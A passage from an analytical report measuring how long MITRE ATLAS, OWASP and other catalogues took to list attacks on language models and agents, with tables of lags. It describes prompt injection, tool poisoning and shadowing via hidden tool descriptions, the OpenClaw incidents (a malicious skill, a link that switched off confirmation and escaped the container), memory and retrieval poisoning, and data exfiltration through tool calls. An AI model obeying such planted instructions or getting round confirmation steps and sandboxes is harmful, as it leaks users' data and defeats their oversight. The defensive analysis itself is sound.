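3. If a tool would help, the model writes a request with the tool's name and those details. The model runs nothing itself, and its output is still only text.
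4. The software reads the request and runs the tool, sometimes after asking the user to confirm.
5. The software pastes the tool's result into the context window.
6. The model reads the result and either answers the user or requests another tool.

The model's request in step 3 depends on everything in its context window, including the descriptions from step 1 and any earlier results from step 5. Outsiders often write both the descriptions and the results. In step 4, the software receives only a well-formed request, with no indication of whether the user's wishes or a stranger's planted sentence led the model to write it. The software then runs the tool with whatever access the user has granted.

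A catalogue entry on misused tools therefore has to direct the analyst to what each tool can do and what untrusted text the model may have read before using it. For poisoned tools, the entry has to direct the analyst to who wrote the tool, what the model reads about it, and who can change it after installation.

### Misused tools and the ChatGPT plugins

In May 2023, Rehberger made public an attack on ChatGPT. An attacker could feed it a malicious website through a plugin, take control of the chat session and extract the conversation history. This "ChatGPT Plugin Privacy Leak" was one of the incidents on which MITRE based its generative-AI entries of October 2023.

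In that case the plugin mainly let the attack in, and the image link carried the data out. Greshake and colleagues had already made their mock application misuse its tools, so the earliest defensible starting date is February 2023.

OWASP's list had two relevant headings by version 1.0, dated 1 August 2023. "Insecure Plugin Design" concerns plugins that accept whatever the model sends them and do too little to control access. "Excessive Agency" concerns systems with more functions, permissions or independence than their task requires. The delay was two to three months counted from the ChatGPT demonstration, or five to six months counted from the mock application.

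OWASP dropped the plugin heading from its 2025 edition but kept "Excessive Agency", which has remained more useful because it applies however the attacker gets in. An analyst who asks whether an assistant needs permission to delete files will limit the harm even from attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, the heading gives little guidance on how to test a system, because it describes a condition rather than an attack.

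MITRE's entry, "LLM Plugin Compromise", has a creation date of 25 October 2023, which is 147 to 177 days after the ChatGPT demonstration and 239 to 266 days after the mock application. The name was misleading because, in the attacks the entry was meant to cover, the plugin usually works correctly but carries out a request that should not have been made. An analyst who took the name literally might have tested each plugin for programming errors, found none and looked no further.

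In September 2025 MITRE changed the entry's name to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". In the version last revised on 31 July 2026, the attacker uses access to an agent to "invoke tools the agent has access to". MITRE notes that an agent may have tools its users cannot reach directly, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to do more than a user could. The entry also covers links that open an installed application and make it do something, even when that application is not on the agent's list of tools. Such links may avoid the usual request for confirmation.

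### The agent releases of ATLAS

The renaming was part of ATLAS version 5.0.0, which MITRE developed with Zenity and which was the first release to concentrate on agents. Fourteen of its fifteen additions concern agents' configuration, context, credentials and data, and the fifteenth is "Triggered" prompt injection. The additions let an analyst follow an attack on an agent from start to finish.

| Stage | Entry | What the attacker does |
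|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance inside the system | Discover AI Agent Configuration | Finds out what the agent knows, which tools it has and what events start it |
| Theft of credentials | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Reads the keys that the agent uses to reach other services |
| Weakening of defences | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes the agent's instructions or switches off a confirmation step |
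| Collection | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Makes the agent fetch documents or records |
| Removal of data | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Has the agent send the data out as part of an ordinary-looking action |

The last row covers a way to send out data that doesn't need an image link. A chat program that blocks images from unknown addresses still lets an agent send an e-mail, edit a shared document or update a customer record. MITRE explains that the attacker can hide data in the details the model fills in for any of these actions, and grades the technique as "realized".

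None of the fifteen additions covers tools with malicious descriptions. Despite its name, "Tool Definitions" covers reconnaissance, in which an attacker learns which tools an agent has in order to choose a target. An analyst searching version 5.0.0 for attacks that use tool definitions would have found this entry, which describes a different problem.

MITRE's tactic "Lateral Movement", in which an attacker moves from one system to another, has a creation date of 27 October 2025. MITRE describes agents as attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary users. According to Zenity, the first ATLAS update of 2026 added entries on harvesting credentials through an agent's tools, poisoning the data those tools read, destroying data, and "AI Agent Clickbait", in which a deceptive web page gets an agent to click a button or copy code. All four have a creation date of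 25 November 2025, so they were in MITRE's records at least 37 days before any 2026 release.

Clickbait is only partly new, although Zenity, which contributed to these entries, presents it as a class that traditional security models do not contain. In Zenity's invented example, a purchasing agent reads instructions hidden in a web page's metadata, then downloads a file and processes it with an internal tool. Analysts could have filed this under "Indirect" since 2023. The newer part is that a misleading button can direct an agent that sees a screen and clicks on it, without any planted instruction.

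The same update included an entry called "AI Service API". On 3 November 2025 Microsoft reported SesameOp, a backdoor found in the wild that received its commands through an OpenAI API, so that the attacker's traffic looked like normal use of an AI service. MITRE created the entry, which cites Microsoft's report, on 24 December, 51 days later, and published it in the new year. MITRE had been much slower to catalogue prompt injection.

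### Tools that carry hostile instructions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Before that, developers often had to write a separate connection for each application. With MCP, someone can publish a tool once and any compatible agent can use it, so agents routinely load tool descriptions written by strangers.

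In April 2025, Invariant Labs published a notice demonstrating what it called tool poisoning attacks. These exploit step 1 of a tool call, when the model reads the tool's full description but the user may see only a name or summary. The tool's author can therefore hide instructions in the description. These might tell the model to collect extra data, put it in an unnecessary field, or not mention what it has done.

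In a variant that MITRE calls tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. The model reads all its tool descriptions together, so a hostile tool can redirect a trusted tool's output without ever running. An analyst relying on a log of tool calls would see only the trusted tool.

MITRE now separates three ways of poisoning a tool, and distinguishes them from the case where an honest tool fetches dishonest data.

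| Hostile element | ATLAS entry | Example | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description the model reads | Definition and Instructions | Hidden text tells the model to gather data the task doesn't need | Demonstrated |
| The tool's code | Implementation | An e-mail tool sends the message and secretly copies in the attacker | Realized |
| The reply from a malicious tool | Runtime Response | A false error message steers the model towards another action | Feasible |
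| Data that an honest tool fetches | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | A planted record in a company database | Feasible |

These attacks need different defences. A scanner that looks for suspicious language in tool descriptions can catch some attacks of the first kind, but none where only the code is malicious, because no malicious instruction reaches the model. The model requests an e-mail and the tool does something else. MITRE cites a backdoored e-mail tool for the Postmark service as a real case, and warns that installed copies may remain harmful after the registry removes the package. If a legitimate tool fetches planted data, removing the tool achieves little, so the developer has to restrict what the agent may do after reading that data.

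### When poisoned tools entered the catalogues

OWASP published its first guide to threats against agents in February 2025, about two months before Invariant Labs' notice, so the guide could cover the misuse of tools in general but could not draw on the demonstration. On 10 December OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a separate list from the one for language models. A poisoned tool fits under "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", which concerns components from third parties, but neither heading is devoted to poisoned descriptions.

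MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104) is the first ATLAS entry about publishing such tools. It covers attackers who put poisoned tools in software registries or offer them as remote services. The unsigned profile *MITRE ATLAS* places it, on secondhand evidence, in version 5.4.0 of February 2026. The numbering supports that date, since MITRE's July 2026 file lists the techniques immediately before and after it as created on 28 and 30 January 2026.

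AML.T0104 is missing from that sequence. MITRE seems to have merged it into a broader entry, "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts", which also covers datasets and models. An archived copy of the May 2026 edition of *MITRE ATLAS* still listed "Publish Poisoned Datasets" as a separate technique, so the merger probably happened in June or July. If a risk assessment from the spring cites AML.T0104, a reader will not find that number in its place in the July edition.

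"AI Agent Tool Poisoning", which covers the attack itself and not just publishing, has a creation date of 30 March 2026. In this case MITRE probably released the entry the same day, because ecosyste.ms recorded a change to MITRE's public data repository early on 31 March UTC, when it was still 30 March in the United States. MITRE added the three sub-techniques on 31 July. The one on descriptions cites the Invariant Labs notice.

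The lags below run from April 2025. Each is a range because the starting point is a month.

| Entry | Date | Coverage | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, Indirect | 25 October 2023 | Planted text in anything the model reads | −553 to −524 |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | 10 December 2025 | Tool misuse and supply-chain risks in general | 224–253 |
| ATLAS, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | February 2026 | Offering poisoned tools to the public | 277–333 |
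| ATLAS, AI Agent Tool Poisoning | 30 March 2026 | Poisoned tools of every kind | 334–363 |
| ATLAS, Definition and Instructions | 31 July 2026 | Hostile text in a tool's description | 457–486 |

Whether "Indirect" belongs in the table is debatable. Its definition covers tool descriptions, since the model reads them and they come from someone other than the user. But the entry's examples are databases and websites, which would have led many analysts to check the data the agent reads while it works, not its tool descriptions. A tool's description enters the context window earlier, when the user connects the tool, and stays there for every later task. MITRE now treats hostile tool descriptions and hostile data retrieved by an honest tool as different attacks, and refers readers to "Indirect" for the second.

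### OpenClaw, January and February 2026

OpenClaw's add-ons are called skills, and users share them through a registry. In its investigation of 9 February 2026, MITRE described four cases.

| Date | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control panels that owners had left open to the internet | The researcher read stored credentials, then gained full control of the agent's container through chat prompts |
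| 26 January | A skill with a hidden malicious prompt | The skill could run any code on the user's system, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour |
| 1 February | A link to a crafted web page | One click changed the agent's settings and let the attacker run commands on the computer outside the container |
| 3 February | A web page whose text imitated the agent's internal control markers | The agent ran a script that left lasting instructions and then took further commands from a remote server |

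The attack of 1 February turned off the confirmation step that would have warned the user, then escaped from its container, a sealed-off environment meant to keep a program away from the rest of the computer. Two of the four cases began with ordinary failures: an administrator's panel open to the internet, and software that did not check where a request came from. The agent made those failures worse because whoever controlled it also had its credentials and tools.

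Sundar (2026) announced the report in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* and said that mapping the attacks had revealed "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation, and changes to the agent's configuration. Prioritizing them is sensible, since a safeguard at a shared step can interrupt several attacks. However, the sample is only four cases, and all of them came to MITRE's attention because the security community was already discussing OpenClaw.

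The countermeasures were least complete for the attack of 1 February. MITRE's table lists "Still Under Investigation" for the malicious link, the changed configuration and the escape from the container, which make up nearly the whole attack. An analyst who read the report that week would have known the right questions to ask, but would have had little to recommend beyond updating the software.

The creation dates in the July file help identify some of the seven techniques that MITRE counted as new. "Escape to Host" is dated 30 January, as are entries on exploiting software flaws to steal credentials, exploiting them to get past defences, and using an agent as a channel for an attacker's commands. "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" comes just before these in the numbering. These five are likely candidates, and all had probably entered ATLAS by the February release.

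Two of these dates look too early. MITRE dated "Escape to Host" two days before the case that best illustrates it, and the entry on command channels four days before HiddenLayer's demonstration of 3 February. MITRE may have seen the research before it became public, or started the entries for the January cases and rewritten them as others came in. A safer end point for measuring the delay for "Escape to Host" is 9 February, when the report published it, 15 days after the first case and eight days after the attack that used the technique.

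### Why this case moved faster

Most agent entries in 2025 came from outside contributors, whose proposals had to wait for the next release. But for OpenClaw, MITRE's own analysts investigated the incidents and wrote the entries.

The analysts also already had most of the catalogue entries they needed. Six of the entries in the report's table were created on 30 September 2025, including those on poisoned memory, changed configuration and data theft through tools, and two more were created on 25 November. If OpenClaw had become popular a year earlier, they would have had to write all eight before they could fill in the table.

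Much of the new material was also borrowed. "Escape to Host" and the two entries on exploiting software flaws are adapted from techniques that had been in ATT&CK for years. Adapting an existing entry takes less thought than defining a new kind of attack, but it can introduce mistakes. In the July file, for example, the entries on stealing credentials and on evading defences both link to the same ATT&CK technique.

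MITRE's procedures had also changed. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May that the team had produced its first "Rapid Response Report", part of a faster process for analysing major incidents. They do not name OpenClaw, but the description and the timing fit. The SesameOp entry suggests that MITRE was already speeding up before OpenClaw, so publicity alone cannot explain the quick response. Publicity surely helped, though, because MITRE could not easily wait for the next scheduled update when the agent was spreading quickly and had been compromised four times in ten days.

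The 15-day lag for OpenClaw also overstates the improvement over earlier attacks, because it is counted from the first incident involving one product, whereas the lag for prompt injection is counted from the first demonstration of the attack class. The poisoned skill of 26 January used an attack that Invariant Labs had demonstrated the previous April, and the planted web page of 3 February used indirect injection, which was then three years old. Counted from the first demonstration of the attack, the lag for the poisoned skill is nine to eleven months.

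MITRE can now respond quickly to a widely discussed incident. It may still take much longer to add an attack class that researchers have described but that has not yet caused a well-known incident. For example, the September release came out between the Invariant Labs notice and the poisoned skill, but it had no entry on the subject.

### What the February entries left out

Several features of the OpenClaw cases had no specific entry until 30 March, when MITRE created a further group.

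"AI Supply Chain Rug Pull" describes an attacker who publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then replaces it with a malicious version in an update. Suppose a company reviewed a tool's description and code in December 2025, found nothing wrong and let its staff connect an agent to it. If the tool's author changed either of them in February, the agent would have loaded the new version under the old approval. That winter's version of ATLAS had the general heading "AI Supply Chain Compromise", which covers the case but includes no warning that each update makes the earlier review out of date. MITRE conveys this in the new entry by explaining that people look hardest at a component when they first consider it.

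MITRE's entry "AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation" came 63 days after the poisoned skill, but it fits that case imperfectly. In the OpenClaw demonstration, researchers exploited weaknesses in an interface to make the skill look trustworthy. The entry mostly describes attackers who earn trust through real downloads, stars and a history of legitimate projects. An analyst who follows it would check whether an author's record is genuine, but should also check whether the registry's counters can be manipulated, which the entry does not mention.

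"Machine Compromise: Local AI Agent" covers the result of the 1 February attack, in which controlling the agent gave the attacker control of the whole computer. It has the same creation date, 57 days after the attack.

ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 101 by May 2026, not counting sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter describe a MITRE filter that sorts techniques by maturity, so that users can shorten the list and separate emerging threats from established ones. The filter depends on accurate maturity grades, and at least one grade looks too low. "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning" was still graded only "feasible" in the July file, although Zenity's researchers had poisoned the data behind a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in August 2024.

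An analyst who filtered out the "feasible" techniques would keep "RAG Poisoning", which MITRE grades as "demonstrated" and which covers the Copilot exercise. But they would lose the entry that extends the warning to every other source an agent's tools can read, such as a code repository or a business application with no search index.

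## How long the delays were and what caused them

By the end of July 2026, ATLAS had a named entry for eight of the nine attack classes covered so far. The delays ranged from about eight to 29 months, with a median of just over 13. Release dates explain only a small part of their length. For most of the attacks, MITRE published several editions of ATLAS during the delay. It tended to add attacks in batches, often when an outside company helped it rewrite part of the catalogue.

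### The nine attack classes compared

Each lag in the table is counted in days from the earliest demonstration on a real model, even if the researchers used a mock application. The ATLAS lags end on the entry's creation date, which can differ from the publication date. For NIST, the last column covers only the January 2024 edition.

| Attack class | First public demonstration | Umbrella entry in ATLAS | Named entry in ATLAS | OWASP and NIST |
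|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 5 September 2022 | None earlier | 25 October 2023 (415) | OWASP 299, NIST 486 |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | None earlier | 25 October 2023 (239–266) | OWASP 123–150, NIST 310–337 |
| Misused tools | February 2023 | None earlier | 25 October 2023 (239–266) | OWASP 154–181 |
| Image link | By 14 April 2023 | 25 October 2023 (194) | 15 April 2025 (732) | OWASP example scenario, 567–596 |
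| Poisoned memory | By 5 May 2023 | 25 October 2023 (173) | 30 September 2025 (879) | No OWASP heading of its own |
| Self-copying prompts | By 5 May 2023 | 25 October 2023 (173) | 12 March 2025 (677) | No OWASP heading of its own |
| Retrieval poisoning | 12 February 2024 | 25 October 2023 (−110) | 12 March 2025 (394) | OWASP shared heading, 263–292 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 2 April 2024 | 25 October 2023 (−160) | None after 850 days | No OWASP heading of its own |
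| Poisoned tools | April 2025 | 25 October 2023 (−553 to −524) | 30 March 2026 (334–363) | OWASP shared headings, 224–253 |

The umbrella entries appeared between 553 days before an attack's demonstration and 194 days after it. For planted text, OWASP's lag would be 116 days shorter if measured to 1 July 2023, when its heading for prompt injection appeared. The named entries in ATLAS appeared 239 to 879 days after the demonstration. The lag for self-copying prompts falls to between 515 and 545 days if MITRE published that entry in October 2024.

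### Why the median is too low

The median of the eight completed ATLAS lags is 405 days, using the midpoint where a lag is a range. This excludes many-shot jailbreaking, which still had no entry after 850 days. Excluding such unfinished cases, which statisticians call censored, makes the median too low because they tend to be the slow ones. Including many-shot jailbreaking raises the median to 415 days, the fifth of nine values, however long its final lag turns out to be.

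A correction of ten days is small, but the table probably omits other unlisted attacks, because people write less about attacks that never get an entry. If three more unlisted classes had each gone more than two years without an entry, the median would be about 700 days.

Adding one more case to the nine would raise the median lag from 415 days to 546, so the evidence supports little more precision than "more than a year". The case is "Call Chains", an entry MITRE created on 30 March 2026 about paths in an agent's software that lead from a user's input or the model's output to a function that runs code. An attacker who finds such a path can try to exploit it by prompt injection. The entry in MITRE's July file cites a paper from September 2023, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (RCE is remote code execution), which makes the lag 912 to 941 days. The comparison isn't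 exact, because the entry concerns finding the paths, and the general entry on prompt injection partly covered their exploitation from October 2023.

Delays for recent attacks also look shorter than they are, because classes not yet catalogued have no final delay to record. For a class first demonstrated in April 2025, the longest delay that could have been recorded by the end of July 2026 is 486 days.

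### How many attacks are waiting at any time

An analyst would like to know how many demonstrated attacks a catalogue lacks on a given day. Queueing theory has a simple formula for this, known as Little's law:

N = λ × W

Here N is the average number of attack classes that researchers have demonstrated but the catalogue does not yet name, λ is the number of new classes per year, and W is the mean lag in years. Each new class waits W years on average, so the classes that arrive in one year wait λ × W years in total. If the number of waiting classes is neither growing nor shrinking, dividing that total by one year gives N.

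The nine classes appeared over about two years and seven months, or roughly three a year. The mean lag is 533 days, or 1.46 years, counting many-shot jailbreaking at the 850 days it had waited. The formula uses the mean, which is higher than the median because a few waits were very long. Multiplying the rate by the mean lag gives 3 × 1.46 = 4.4, so an analyst who relied on ATLAS alone would, on average, have had no named entry for four or five known classes.

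The actual queue was not in the steady state that the formula assumes, in which attacks arrive at a roughly constant rate and the catalogue lists them after a roughly constant delay.

| Date | Classes demonstrated | Named in ATLAS | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2023 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 January 2024 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 January 2025 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 January 2026 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 31 July 2026 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

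The queue shrank whenever MITRE added a batch of entries and grew between batches. The last two counts are too low, because researchers have kept finding attacks since April 2025 but none of the nine classes was new after that date. If attacks arrived faster than the maintainers could list them, the queue would keep growing and the formula would give the wrong answer. The formula also fails for a class that never gets an entry, because its lag never ends. Many-shot jailbreaking may be one of these, in which case 4.4 is too low.

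The result depends even more on what counts as a class. In July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) added 18 techniques to its list of prompt injection methods in a single update. Most of them are presumably variants that need no new safeguard. If all 18 counted as classes, and CrowdStrike made only one such update a year, the queue would hold about 26 classes.

### Release schedules

The time between editions doesn't explain the long delays in ATLAS well. If MITRE had added each class in the first edition after its demonstration, none would have waited more than about seven months. The image link missed five editions and poisoned memory missed seven.

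Schedules matter much more for the other two lists. OWASP left 21 months between its last two editions, so an attack that appeared just after the earlier one had to wait that long even if everyone agreed it belonged on the list. NIST's two final editions came out 14 months apart. An attack that appears at a random time between editions waits half the interval on average, or about ten months for OWASP's latest one.

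Delays can also add up when one catalogue refers to another. OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS. Invicti reports that the appendix cites a fixed version of each framework, which keeps the references from breaking when MITRE renames or merges entries. But MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the appendix will fall further behind until OWASP revises it.

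### Rules of evidence

A maintainer may also wait for proof that an attack matters. ATLAS formally requires little proof, since a research result is enough for its lowest maturity grade, "feasible". MITRE also drew on academic research before it introduced the grades in September 2025. By the "feasible" standard, direct prompt injection qualified in September 2022 and many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024.

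MITRE may be stricter in practice than its rule requires. Fourteen entries in its July file have the creation date 30 September 2025, and all concern agents or the data that assistants can reach. MITRE grades thirteen as "demonstrated", one as "realized" and none as "feasible". Perhaps contributors mostly propose attacks that they have already tried on a product, although MITRE may also have raised some grades since September. MITRE does grade some other attacks as "feasible", such as poisoning the data that an agent's tools fetch.

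MITRE's standard of evidence can't have been the main cause of its delay in cataloguing memory poisoning. Greshake and colleagues had shown the attack on a mock application by May 2023, and Rehberger showed it on a real product, ChatGPT, in May 2024. MITRE still took another 16 months to add an entry.

### Broad entries and full lists

Maintainers may feel less pressure to describe an attack once a broader entry covers it. The table is consistent with this explanation. Six of the nine classes had a broader entry in ATLAS before they were demonstrated or within about six months afterwards. Their median wait for a named entry was about 700 days, counting many-shot jailbreaking as still waiting. The median for the other three classes was about 250 days.

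That comparison exaggerates the effect. The three attacks without an umbrella entry prompted MITRE to rewrite the catalogue in October 2023, so they were bound to benefit from the rewrite. Three of the other six were already public by then. MITRE could have described them in the same edition, but it wrote one general entry for indirect injection, which analysts could cite while they waited for more detail. The dates can't show whether MITRE decided this entry was enough or hadn't got round to writing more specific ones.

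OWASP's list has only ten entries, so OWASP has to merge attacks. In 2026 it put instructions that persist in memory under "Prompt Injection". It also widened "Improper Output Handling" to include programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's answer, which is how the image link attack works. Both attacks are described in the text of these entries, not in their headings.

A merged attack can also lose its place if its heading is removed. "Improper Output Handling" fell from fifth place to tenth in the same edition that widened it. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, said it dropped because everything above it had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safer. If OWASP removes the heading from the next edition, as it removed the one on plugins from the 2025 edition, the image-link attack will need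 another heading.

### Who writes the entries

At least five of the eight named entries in ATLAS came in releases that MITRE prepared with an outside company. Microsoft worked on the October 2023 release, which added entries on direct injection, indirect injection and tool misuse. Zenity supplied the entry on retrieval poisoning and worked with MITRE on the September 2025 release, which added an entry on memory poisoning.

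This looks like the strongest single cause, and the delay for retrieval poisoning can be roughly divided in two. Zenity launched its catalogue in October 2024, eight months after the *PoisonedRAG* preprint, and MITRE created "RAG Poisoning" about five months later. If Zenity's catalogue included the technique from the start, around 60% of the 394 days passed before anyone had written an entry that MITRE could adopt. MITRE needed the remaining time to review, adapt and release it.

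MITRE described ATLAS in 2023 as a collaboration with well over 100 government, academic and industry organisations, but the large additions came through one or two partners at a time, and the catalogue grew in bursts. According to Vectra AI, it had 84 techniques by November 2025, 18 more than in September. It therefore gained half as many techniques in those two months as in the previous four years.

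Relying on contributors affects which attacks enter ATLAS as well as when. The techniques that Zenity contributed concern assistants and agents, which its products protect. An attack that no contributor has a reason to write up may stay out. Many-shot jailbreaking could be an example, since a company that protects agents has little to gain from describing a weakness that developers have to fix inside the model. But the technique entries in ATLAS don't record who proposed them, so outsiders can't check how contributors affect the selection. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, lists the contributors to each release.

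MITRE has tried to reduce this dependence. Its analysts wrote the OpenClaw entries themselves. Cunningham (2026), who manages research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists better "community workflows" and faster incident reports among the centre's aims. If these changes last, the lags in the table will be a poor guide to future ones.

### How OWASP weighed incidents against judgement in 2026

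The edition that OWASP dates to 3 August 2026 is the first in which recorded incidents affect the ranking. Hundreds of practitioners voted, as before. According to ReversingLabs, the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and built classifiers to sort them into categories. The classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the records (86%). The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

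The project leaders gave the data a low weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, and because a single noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of people who work on these systems daily. They thought a weight of one quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when that judgement and the data differed widely, but too little for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

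The two measures differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh. "Excessive Agency" rose from sixth to third, with strong support from both measures.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti reports that the OWASP project calls this a "defense effect" and considers it the main reason prompt injection kept first place.

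The explanation is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because a low count could also mean that successful attacks are rare or that victims don't notice or report them. Classification may also lower the count. When a planted e-mail makes an assistant leak documents, someone could reasonably file the incident under the disclosure of sensitive information, which ranked high on both measures. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving prompt injection faster than models are improving at detecting it. If he is right, the defence effect could still be real, but only if the protection comes mainly from limits outside the model, such as restricted permissions.

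The stated weights may not be enough to produce the result either. As an illustration, first place on either measure could earn ten points, second place nine, and anything outside the top ten none. Prompt injection would then get 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, and a risk ranked second on both measures would overtake it with nine. Either the voters put prompt injection much further ahead than a simple ranking shows, or the project leaders used the defence effect as a reason to keep it ahead.

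### Does counting incidents lengthen the wait?

OWASP's scoring method probably delays the listing of newly discovered attacks, because a quarter of each score depends on recorded incidents. An attack class that researchers demonstrated last month will have no incidents in the databases until attackers use it, somebody notices, and somebody files a report. Until then, it gets nothing for that quarter of its score while competing for one of ten places against risks with years of records.

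OWASP's history also suggests that requiring incident data can delay entries. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project began the list in 2023, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking. The original list named direct prompt injection 116 days before ATLAS did. If the project had required incident data in 2023, it would have had very little to rank.

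The classifiers presumably sorted incidents into risks that the project had already defined, so their results could show that a known risk was more common than people thought but were unlikely to reveal a new one. Evidence of new attacks would more likely be among the 1,075 records that lacked enough detail, or among those that a classifier had forced into the nearest existing category.

Incident data can shorten the delay for harms that are already common but that experts underrate, such as misinformation in the 2026 list. OWASP (2026) quotes Wilson as saying that the evidence sharpened how the project prioritises risk. This is a sensible use of incident data in a list that ranks known risks. A problem arises only when an analyst treats the list as a record of everything attackers can do.

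Maintainers have good reasons to filter, even though filtering delays entries. An analyst with a limited budget needs to know what to fix first, and a long list of laboratory attacks doesn't help with that. MITRE also has to revise, merge and regrade the entries it publishes. The maturity filter in ATLAS seems the better compromise, because MITRE can list an attack early and let users decide how much evidence they want. OWASP could get a similar effect by publishing a short supplement of demonstrated attacks that have few recorded incidents.

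### Older security lists

ATT&CK has a stricter standard for inclusion than ATLAS. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". Its record on AI attacks therefore shows what happens when maintainers wait for criminals to use an attack before listing it.

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026, and its release notes list "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main additions. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site for security exams, marks nine additions as new, including "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Direct Prompt Injection". That count matches the increase in MITRE's totals for ordinary business networks, from 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in the April version to 227 and 479 in the October version.

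| Attack | Demonstration to ATLAS | Demonstration to ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 415 days | 1,499 days |
| Indirect prompt injection | 239–266 days | 1,323–1,350 days |

The most likely reason for the difference of almost three years is the standard of evidence, because ATT&CK records what attackers actually do. The October version fits this explanation, since it also documents recent intrusions, including an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE may also have seen no need to duplicate entries that ATLAS already had, and the release notes don't show which reason mattered more. Neither ignorance nor release schedules can explain the difference, because MITRE maintains both catalogues and updates ATT&CK about every six months.

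ATT&CK had no technique named for prompt injection until October. Many security teams know ATT&CK much better than ATLAS, so the longer lag is the one that matters to them. ATT&CK did already cover some uses of AI by attackers. For example, Rees lists "Query Public AI Services" without marking it as new.

The US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, is harder to compare. Each record covers one flaw in a particular product, and the flaw normally has a public identifier and a short description before NIST's analysts add a severity score and other details. A delay there means that a known flaw is waiting for analysis. An attack class missing from ATLAS may have no agreed name or definition, and somebody has to decide that it is a separate kind of attack before anyone can process it. NIST's analysis slowed sharply in early 2024, leaving a large backlog. The steady-state assumption does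 not hold for such a backlog, because records arrive faster than analysts complete them.

### A test of coverage

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) measures how well ATT&CK covers attacks carried out with AI. The researchers studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. The account holders were using Claude models to help attack other systems, so the study doesn't measure how well any catalogue covers attacks on models themselves.

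All 13,873 observed actions fitted an existing category, but the study found that ATT&CK had no identifier for the behaviour that set the most dangerous attackers apart. In a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers built software around Claude that let it chain the stages of an intrusion and decide for itself what to do next. That group received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. It used 30 techniques, while dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (r = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

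The perfect match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map the activity to ATT&CK. Accounts whose activity was hard to describe in ATT&CK's terms may have been left out. They also extracted the actions as techniques from the start. The risk scores are Anthropic's own and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The finding about orchestration depends less on these choices, because it concerns how the attackers combined techniques that ATT&CK already listed.

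The study's mapping was also partly out of date by the time it was published. Its largest category, "Defense Evasion" (the tactic for avoiding detection), appeared in the activity of 84.4% of the accounts. MITRE had split that tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" on 28 April 2026, five weeks before the study came out. Guru and colleagues wrote in June that Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover autonomous operations.

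## Published risk analyses and rules that relied on an earlier list

A risk analysis keeps any gaps its checklist had at the time of writing, and people may use it for years. Several published analyses and one European law leave out attacks that researchers had already demonstrated. In most of these cases, a catalogue already listed the missing attack, but the writers had used an old edition or chosen a narrower scope.

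### Telling the reasons apart

Three dates matter: when researchers first demonstrated the attack, when the catalogue added it, and when the analyst did the work.

| Order of events | Why the attack is missing |
|---|---|
| Analysis, demonstration, entry | Nobody had shown the attack yet, so the analyst omitted nothing known |
| Demonstration, analysis, entry | The catalogue lacked it (catalogue lag) |
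| Demonstration, entry, analysis | The analyst used an old edition or judged the attack out of scope |

A reader has to know which edition the analyst used to tell apart the two explanations in the last row. If that edition had the entry, the analyst left it out by choice or by oversight. Analysts rarely explain their omissions, so "out of scope" is often an inference. Many also don't name the edition, so a reader has to work it out from the names and number of entries they mention.

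### ENISA's list of December 2021

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* on 14 December 2021, partly to help governments and companies with their own risk analyses. The report covers 40 common algorithms, including some that process text. ENISA started from a list of threats it had published in 2020. It then added to the list from more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and consulted a working group of experts.

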